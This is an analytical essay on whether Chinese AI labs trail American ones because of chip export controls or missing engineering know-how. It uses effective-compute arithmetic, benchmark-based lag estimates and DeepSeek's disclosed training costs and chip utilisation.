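# Telling a chip shortage from a know-how shortage when an AI lab lags behind

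## What a follower's lag is and what could cause it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A small number of companies, usually called labs, build the most capable ones. The leader is the lab or country with the most capable models at a given date, and a follower is one that reaches the same capability later. The lag is the time between the leader's first model at a given capability and the follower's.

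Governments watch China's lag most closely. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release models that match the best American ones some months after the American models come out. These labs may have too few of the specialised chips that models need, partly because the United States has restricted sales of those chips since 2022. Or they may lack engineering knowledge that the leading American labs keep to themselves. Both could be true, and outsiders have trouble telling them apart because either shortage produces the same visible result, a weaker model on a given date.

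### How labs make a model, and what chips contribute

Labs make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, into a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts each next token a little better. In post-training, engineers turn this general predictor into a useful assistant. They train it on worked examples. They also have it attempt tasks, and an automatic procedure reinforces whatever led to good attempts.

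Training compute is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations by a computer, spent on producing one released model. As a rule of thumb, pretraining compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before any post-training. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used the rule in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* to estimate the training compute of each of 809 models.

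AI chips perform huge numbers of calculations at once, and only a few companies can make them, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. An ordinary processor would be far too slow at these calculations. AI chips also need a specialised kind of memory that is in short supply.

A lab's compute access is all the chips it can use, owned or rented, and it has to divide them among training runs, experiments and serving its users. Most of the compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A lab with far fewer chips can still match a rival's training compute on one model by giving that model a larger share of them, which complicates the diagnosis. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the research institute RAND, compares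 such a lab to a firm with fewer production lines, which can still turn out a flagship product but makes fewer goods at higher cost and tries fewer new ones. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the point to countries and argues that the decisive factor is how much computing power China can concentrate in a single lab, whatever the country's total. A chip shortage may therefore lead a lab to run fewer experiments without shrinking its training runs.

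### Know-how

Compute efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a unit of training compute, stated as a multiple of another lab's. Know-how is the methods, data preparation and engineering skill that raise this efficiency, whether written down or known only through practice.

Data filtering is probably the easiest example to grasp. Text from the web is full of duplicates, spam and boilerplate, and training on a useless token takes as much arithmetic as training on a useful one. A lab that knows which pages to drop, and how much code or mathematics to mix in, gets a better model from the same number of FLOP.

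Another example is keeping a large training run stable. Thousands of chips work on one model for weeks or months, and some of them fail. Sometimes the model's prediction error, which should fall steadily, jumps and stays high, so the engineers have to return to a saved copy and lose the work done since. Experienced teams know which settings stay stable at large scale and which work only in small trials.

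Labs can also differ in how busy they keep their chips. The chips in a cluster must constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for results from another. If one lab's engineers get 45% of the theoretical speed out of their hardware and another's get 30%, the first lab gets 50% more compute from identical chips.

Some of this knowledge is public. DeepSeek has published MLA, a technique that reduces the working memory a model needs when it processes text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades each answer against other answers to the same question. Any lab, including the leaders, can adopt them. Methods that spread this way become shared algorithmic progress, meaning efficiency gains that reach the whole field over time and give no particular lab an advantage.

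Other knowledge is secret. Labs rarely disclose their data recipes or their long records of failed experiments. Epoch AI lists the usual ways such secrets leak, which are gossip between researchers, staff changing employers, and reconstruction from what the leader has made public. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to help others do it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs had their own reasoning models within months. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

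The rest of the know-how is tacit, meaning the people who have it could not write all of it down. An engineer who has overseen several large training runs can often tell a harmless fluctuation in the error curve from the start of a collapse, and has a sense of which fix to try first. A follower would not get this skill by copying the lab's files. It can get it by hiring people who have it, or by having its own staff make enough mistakes on their own runs, which takes chips.

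### Effective compute

A single quantity ties chips and know-how together. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute in FLOP and A is compute efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used this idea to put hardware growth and algorithmic improvement on one graph. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied it to language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves roughly every eight months.

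We can measure A by how much compute a better method saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) formally defines this as the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f to reach the same level, the gain is f. So a lab that needs 10²⁴ FLOP where its rival needs 3 × 10²⁴ has a compute efficiency of 3 relative to that rival.

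Write the equation once for the leader and once for the follower, divide, and the gap between them comes out as a product:

(E of leader / E of follower) = (A of leader / A of follower) × (C of leader / C of follower)

Suppose the leader trained its model with ten times the follower's compute and gets twice as much from each FLOP. The leader's effective compute is then twenty times the follower's. Algorithmic progress that both labs adopt at the same time doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies their efficiency by the same factor. A method that the follower adopts a year late counts as an efficiency gap for that year.

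The equation is a simplification. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation built on effective compute, acknowledges that the framework treats algorithmic progress as one-dimensional, leaves out the availability and quality of data, and ignores how improvements vary with scale. This last omission complicates comparisons between labs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gain f is a function of C, so a method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two at the follower's scale and five at the leader's. The efficiency ratio would then depend on the scale at which it is measured. A can also vary within a lab. Mertens and colleagues found that one company can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in compute efficiency, so any figure for a whole lab is an average of widely varying values.

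Skill at keeping chips busy also fits the equation poorly. It raises the number of FLOP a lab gets from its hardware, so it raises C even though it is know-how. An analyst who attributes the whole compute ratio to a chip shortage will therefore mistake some missing know-how for missing chips.

### Two counterfactual questions

For that reason, it is safer to state the diagnosis in terms of chips and methods than C and A. The two questions are how much of the lag would vanish if the follower had the leader's chips but kept its own methods, and how much would vanish if it had the leader's methods but kept its own chips.

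Take the twentyfold gap again, which combines a tenfold deficit in compute with a twofold deficit in methods. Assume for simplicity that both labs keep their chips equally busy and devote the same share of them to the model. Giving the follower the leader's chips would shrink the gap to twofold, while giving it the leader's methods instead would shrink it to tenfold. Because the two ratios multiply, the natural way to divide the gap is by logarithms. Log 10 is about 77% of log 20, so compute accounts for about 77% of the gap and methods for the other 23%. If effective compute at the frontier grows at a steady percentage rate, months of lag divide in the same proportion, and chips would account for a little under eight months of a hypothetical ten-month lag.

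One of the two shares can be negative. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute might be twice as efficient, perhaps because scarcity forced it to be, which would leave it with a fifth of the leader's effective compute. It would pull ahead if it had the leader's chips, but fall further behind if it used the leader's methods. The chip shortage then explains more than all of the lag, and a follower that trails by several months may have nothing to learn from the leader about efficiency.

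In the questions, "had the leader's chips" could mean that the follower gets them tomorrow or that it has had them for three years. The arithmetic above holds for chips that arrive tomorrow. Over three years, the follower's researchers would have run many more experiments and found better methods, so "kept its own methods" would no longer have a clear meaning.

### Other causes of a lag

Chips and know-how are not the only things that affect a follower's lag. A follower may have copied some of its capability through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That shortens the lag and makes the follower look more efficient than its own methods would.

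A lack of money can look like a shortage of either chips or know-how. According to an Epoch AI essay, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab with a budget gap that large would be short of chips even if no government restricted their sale. Money also helps labs hire researchers. The same essay puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

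An advantage in data is only partly know-how. Skill in filtering text is know-how, but a licensed archive or years of user records is closer to property, and a lab could have excellent methods but little data to apply them to. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets as part of a developer's "secret sauce". That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their measure of a lab's advantage covers more than method.

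A follower may also have different goals. Epoch AI raises the possibility that Chinese labs have chosen a different balance between capability and low cost, which would make their lag on the hardest tests partly a choice. Some of the delay is also the time it takes to respond. Even if a follower learned all of the leader's methods on the day of a release, it would still need to do a new training run, which the essay supposes takes three months, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

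### The chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, including the A100 and H100 from Nvidia, the dominant designer. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose chip-to-chip links it had slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS restricted those chips too in 2023 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory in 2024. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce. BIS then required a licence for the H20, another chip modified for China, and in August 2025 approved its sale in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced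 that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, alongside a 25% tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and on 17 November 2026 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. Two days later a new BIS rule took effect. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison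 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of early December 2026 Washington still bars China from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, though American officials suspect that Chinese buyers evade the ban, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

If a lack of chips causes most of the lag, chip controls can prolong it, and a leak of American methods would shorten it only somewhat. If a lack of know-how causes most of it, chip controls delay the follower less, and secrecy inside the leading labs matters more.

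## Measuring the lag and converting months into compute

To measure a lag, an analyst needs a scale that fits both the leader's old models and the follower's new ones. A single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, works only for a while, because almost every model fails it at first and the best models all score near the maximum later. Converting a gap in scores into a lag also requires knowing how fast scores were rising. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, which could be two weeks of progress or a year.

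### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so the method relies on benchmarks that different models share. If older models have scores on X and Y and newer models have scores on Y and Z, Y links the two groups, and the scores together show how hard each benchmark is.

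Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch gives every model a capability θ and every benchmark a difficulty δ and a slope a, then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

score = σ(a × (θ − δ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb as capability rises past that point. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025),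 also uses the resulting time series to forecast capabilities and estimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

For example, Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model on 25 July 2025, and it scores about 145. No American model has exactly that score, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144 in late March and OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in mid-April. Measured from Gemini, the lag is four months, which is a little too long because the Qwen model is better than Gemini. Measured from o3, it is just over three months, which is a little too short. The essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes this choice and avoids it by fitting a smooth trend line to each side's best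 models and measuring the distance between the lines.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for that Qwen model runs from about 142 to 148. Epoch AI calculates that the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point error changes the measured lag by two to three months. A lag from one pair of models is therefore a rough figure, and an average over several releases is more reliable.

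### Estimates from 2026

Most of the newest estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. This open–closed lag differs from the US–China lag, though analysts often treat them as the same because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Open-weight comparisons include American models such as Amazon's Ergo and leave out closed Chinese ones such as Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in November 2026.

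According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on the ECI by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different composite score, the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from the public release of the first closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open-weight model's parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November, when it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, so by this measure the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months.

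By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, though the model hadn't changed. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so measuring on release day gives the follower's shortest lag for that model. Mixing release-day figures with later ones can make a lag seem to widen or narrow when it hasn't.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it among 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It used the formula above without the slope, applied it to individual tasks, and weighted five fields equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while the best American model in the test, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260.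 Each 400 points represents a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had released GLM-5.2 in June, so the lag was six months.

The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* covers the same two models, using another index from Artificial Analysis. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro behind by 2.2 months and GLM-5.2 by 3.4 months. CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag is almost four times as large.

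### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice between public and held-out tests. Developers can read a public benchmark, train on similar questions and choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own report featured benchmarks on which V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and the list included two tests whose questions are not public. In one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90% and 96%.

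GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern, scoring 91% on GPQA-Diamond, level with Claude Opus 4.8, but 42% on PortBench, where Opus scored 61%. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. Tuning to public benchmarks makes the follower look closer than it is, by about four months in that comparison.

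But tuning is probably not the whole explanation. CAISI's cybersecurity benchmark of 285 hacking puzzles is public, and DeepSeek still scored only 32% on it against GPT-5.5's 71%. GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on the suite's mathematics tests, which left little room to show its lead. Old benchmarks therefore also make the follower look closer, even if nobody has trained on them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared open and closed models using different benchmarks for each period, because a single fixed set becomes misleading over time.

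The length of the tasks matters too. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, when it came out, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested the model on a much longer task, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the most capable American models got to 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the American models used 20 of them on average to take full control, and Kimi K3 used none.

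Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps in a row about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will do so about 5% of the time. The two would score nearly the same on short questions, so short questions usually understate how far the follower lags on long tasks.

It is less clear how much longer the lag is on long tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported UK AISI's finding that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was only slightly longer on simulated networks than on a set of 70 narrow tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model. Outside cybersecurity, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found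 a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete half the time, close to Epoch's average of four. So the strongest evidence for a much longer lag on long tasks comes from hacking, and it may not carry over to other work.

Measuring the lag by release dates introduces an error that no benchmark can correct. A diagnosis depends on the time between when the leader could first build a model and when the follower could, but outsiders see only when each lab published. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and opened access to it on 16 April 2025. Alibaba's July 2025 model was seven months behind o3 by the first date and just over three months behind by the second. If the leader holds finished models back longer than the follower, release dates make the follower look closer. A leader that decides to release more slowly, as Anthropic did in November 2026, shortens the measured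 lag even if its rivals have learned nothing new.

Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached his scores earlier with private models. His dates also contain a small error in the other direction, which overstates the lag. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to publish the parameters on 4 November. Measuring to the launch date cuts the lag from 64 days to 52.

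National figures are also based on the best Chinese model at each date, whichever lab made it, so they show a shorter lag than the typical lab's. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored slightly lower on the ECI than the model Alibaba had released in July. Measured against o3's release, DeepSeek was then seven and a half months behind, while Alibaba had been just over three months behind in July. Of the 324 open models that *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks, only 23 beat every earlier open model. An analyst who wants to know what one lab lacks should use that lab's own releases, because the next steps compare the lag with that lab's chips.

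Test settings can make the estimated lag too long or too short. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so testing only without it would have made the follower look further behind. CAISI also had to switch off the outer safety filters on the American models. If the filters had blocked some of the hacking tasks, the leader would have looked weaker than it was.

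Most of these errors make the follower look closer than it is, so the estimates of two to three months are probably too short. CAISI's estimate of eight months could be too long for ordinary use, since DeepSeek was especially weak in two of the five fields tested, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. Four to eight months is a reasonable working range for the best Chinese models of 2026.

### Converting months into a factor

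Months can't be compared with chips, so the analyst has to turn the lag into a ratio of effective compute. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year. Over L months it grows by a factor of g^(L/12). If the follower's new model matches the one the leader had L months ago, and if equal capability means equal effective compute, the follower is behind by exactly that factor:

gap = g^(L/12)

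Dividing the gap by the ratio of the two labs' training compute leaves the difference in compute efficiency.

Suppose the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and its compute efficiency threefold, so g is 12. A seven-month lag is then a gap of 12^(7/12), or 4.3 times. Mozilla did the same arithmetic with task lengths. The length of task that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag meant they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

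The fourfold figure fits the largest training runs. Epoch AI's table for the ECI lists about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025, which is growth of 3.9-fold a year. But GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher despite using less compute, an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, training compute grew only 1.6-fold a year. Epoch labels both 2025 figures speculative.

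The usual source for efficiency is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. They estimate a halving time of roughly eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8-fold growth a year. Their uncertainty range of about five to 14 months is equivalent to 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold growth a year. Multiplying by four for training compute gives a g between about 7 and 21. The last column of the table below shows the results if efficiency has recently grown much faster, at tenfold a year.

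| Lag | g = 7 | g = 12 | g = 21 | g = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.7× | 1.8× |
| 4 months | 1.9× | 2.3× | 2.8× | 3.4× |
| 7 months | 3.1× | 4.3× | 5.9× | 8.6× |
| 9 months | 4.3× | 6.4× | 9.8× | 16× |
| 14 months | 9.7× | 18× | 35× | 74× |

The nine-month row matches a November 2026 warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

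There is good reason to think that g is now above its historical range. Ho and colleagues' data ends before the first reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024. Since then the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. If twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute produced the 6 points, and each point always requires the same percentage increase, then 14 points would require more than 300-fold growth a year, and a seven-month lag would be a nearly 30-fold gap. ECI points don't convert to FLOP at a fixed rate, so this isn't a usable estimate, but it does suggest that g = 12 understates the gap for recent models. According to an Epoch AI essay from April 2026, reasoning also raised efficiency much more than most other innovations have.

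GPT-5's modest training compute supports the same conclusion. Capability rose faster in this period, so if training compute grew more slowly, efficiency must have grown faster. It would therefore be a mistake to lower compute growth from fourfold to 1.6-fold, keep efficiency growth at threefold and conclude that g is about 5.

Even so, the choice of lag usually matters more than the choice of g. The lag, L, is in the exponent, so doubling it squares the gap. With g at 12, the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 1.5 times if it was two months behind, as DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggest, and 5.2 times if it was eight months behind, as CAISI found. Tripling g from 7 to 21 has a smaller effect, raising the gap for a seven-month lag from 3.1 times to 5.9 times.

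Under the formula, the meaning of a constant lag depends on g. If g is also constant, the follower's effective compute is growing as fast as the leader's. If g has risen, the follower is further behind in effective compute than it used to be, even though the lag in months hasn't changed. The same Epoch essay found that the capability gap between American and Chinese models had stayed roughly steady while the gap in training compute had grown somewhat.

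## Counting the compute and reading training-cost disclosures

A published figure for a lab's compute can refer to the compute used to train one model, the compute used for experiments (trial runs and research, including models the lab never releases), or all the compute the lab has access to. People often confuse the three. A well-known example is DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, which covers only the final run of one model but is often compared with American companies' total spending.

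### Training compute from parameters and tokens

When a lab publishes a model's number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D, outsiders can apply the rule of thumb for pretraining compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from three matrix multiplications that training performs for every token. The first runs the token through the network to get a prediction, the second carries the error in that prediction back to earlier layers, and the third calculates how to adjust each parameter. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, for a total of six operations per parameter.

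Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a network contains a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The others do no work on that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The pretraining compute was therefore about

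6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and close to the speculative estimate for GPT-5.

The rule ignores some of the arithmetic, mainly the comparisons a model makes between each token and the ones before it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses more detailed formulas based on the network's dimensions and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3. The two estimates differ by 12%, which is small compared with the other errors in this diagnosis.

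Post-training compute is harder to count, because labs seldom publish how many tokens a model generated while attempting training tasks. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, but it could matter a lot for later reasoning models.

The rule also works much better for followers than for leaders. Chinese labs often publish their models' parameter counts and sometimes the number of training tokens, while the leading American labs publish neither. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The tenfold ratio is much less certain than the R1 figure, because the o1 estimate is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training.

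### What DeepSeek's cost figures cover

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million.

The GPU-hours are more informative than the dollar cost. DeepSeek ran the job on its own cluster, so the $2 per GPU-hour is a conventional rate, not a price it paid. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's number, but a cost of only $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper chips.

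DeepSeek warns in the technical report that the figure covers only the official training run. It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change or remove one component to see what difference it makes. For example, before committing to a new number format for V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The larger was about the size of DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so one such run takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of V3's pretraining. A comparison needs a second run in the old format, so testing this one component took about 8% as much compute as V3's pretraining, and DeepSeek had many other components to test.

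A rental price excludes salaries and the chips used to serve users. American officials have claimed that distillation also let DeepSeek understate its costs.

DeepSeek disclosed a second, even lower figure in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. The supplementary material put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains. A version of the paper from January had given no cost, according to CTV News. The $294,000 pays only for turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* lists the work: 198 hours for a preliminary version called R1-Zero, 80 hours for R1 itself, and 5,000 chip-hours to prepare training examples. On 512 chips at $2 an hour, this comes to about $295,000.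 (BestHub prints the number of chips as 648, which would give $370,000. CTV News has 512.)

Those hours account for the whole sum, so it includes nothing for earlier trials. In the same supplement, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips and had used them for early experiments with smaller models, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Press reports compared the $294,000 with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. A fairer figure for DeepSeek would combine V3 and R1, for a total of about 2.9 million chip-hours or $5.9 million. Even that might be the wrong comparison, since Altman didn't say whether the $100 million included experiments.

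DeepSeek has reasons to prefer a low figure. It makes the lab look skilled and suggests that the training run needed only chips the lab could buy legally under export controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that the V3 cluster probably broke American rules on supercomputers anyway. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders can't check how many tokens it was trained on.

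### How busy DeepSeek kept its chips

Readers can also use the disclosed hours to calculate utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800's peak as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. V3's pretraining used 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. At peak speed the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. They did 3.3 × 10²⁴, so utilisation was about 35%.

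This is a good result. Denain and Wu, who work at Epoch AI, assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining on H800s, lower than their usual range, because the H800 moves data more slowly than the H100. If DeepSeek had managed only 20%, the same run would have taken 94 days instead of 54.

The comparison makes DeepSeek look slightly better than it should. It did most of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which the chip can process twice as fast as 16-bit. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17%. DeepSeek therefore reached 35% partly by using faster arithmetic and partly by keeping the chips from sitting idle.

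The 8-bit arithmetic was hard to get right. An 8-bit number can take few values, and one unusually large number in a batch forces the rest into a small part of the range, where rounding erases the differences between them. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an outlier would affect only its own group. Its engineers also noticed that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding long lists of 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test. They moved part of the addition to more precise circuits on the same chip. In trials, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error of a model trained in a more precise format.

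Chips could easily sit idle because DeepSeek had spread V3's experts over several servers, and tokens constantly had to travel between them. Left alone, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that runs one batch's communication during another batch's calculation, and it limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The training run never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

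So by late 2024 DeepSeek had plenty of know-how in running chips efficiently, and a lack of such know-how can't explain much of its lag at that time. The lab could still have been behind in the quality of its data or in how much its models learned from each FLOP, which utilisation doesn't measure. DeepSeek also published its efficiency methods, so rivals could adopt them.

The calculation also serves as a rough check on the disclosure, ruling out a gross understatement of the hours but not a moderate one. If DeepSeek had used ten times the hours it reported, utilisation would have been 3.5%, which is implausible for engineers this capable. If it had used twice the hours, utilisation would have been 17%, which is still within the range that Denain and Wu assume.

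### What companies spend on experiments

Labs almost never publish their experiment compute. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), had to disclose something close to it, their spending on compute for research and development, when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that spending had gone to the final training runs of released models. They converted each model's training compute into dollars using assumed ranges for utilisation and rental price, and matched each period of spending with the models released a quarter later. They then compared the results with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

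| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Other research compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

All three companies spent several times as much on experiments and other research as on the models they released. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, V3's $5.6 million would imply $25 million to $58 million of research compute. That range is extrapolated from three other companies, but it is a better guess at V3's development cost than $5.6 million.

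The shares are imprecise, mainly because of the conversion into dollars. With Denain and Wu's ranges of 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, V3's pretraining could have cost from $4 million to $18 million. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Excluding them lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the company's total still includes video research.

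Z.ai's share is probably too high. Its accounts show what it paid outside providers for compute but don't separate out the cost of research on its own machines, so its total research compute cost more than $216 million. MiniMax's total is more complete because the company has no training clusters of its own, a detail ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* takes from the company's prospectus.

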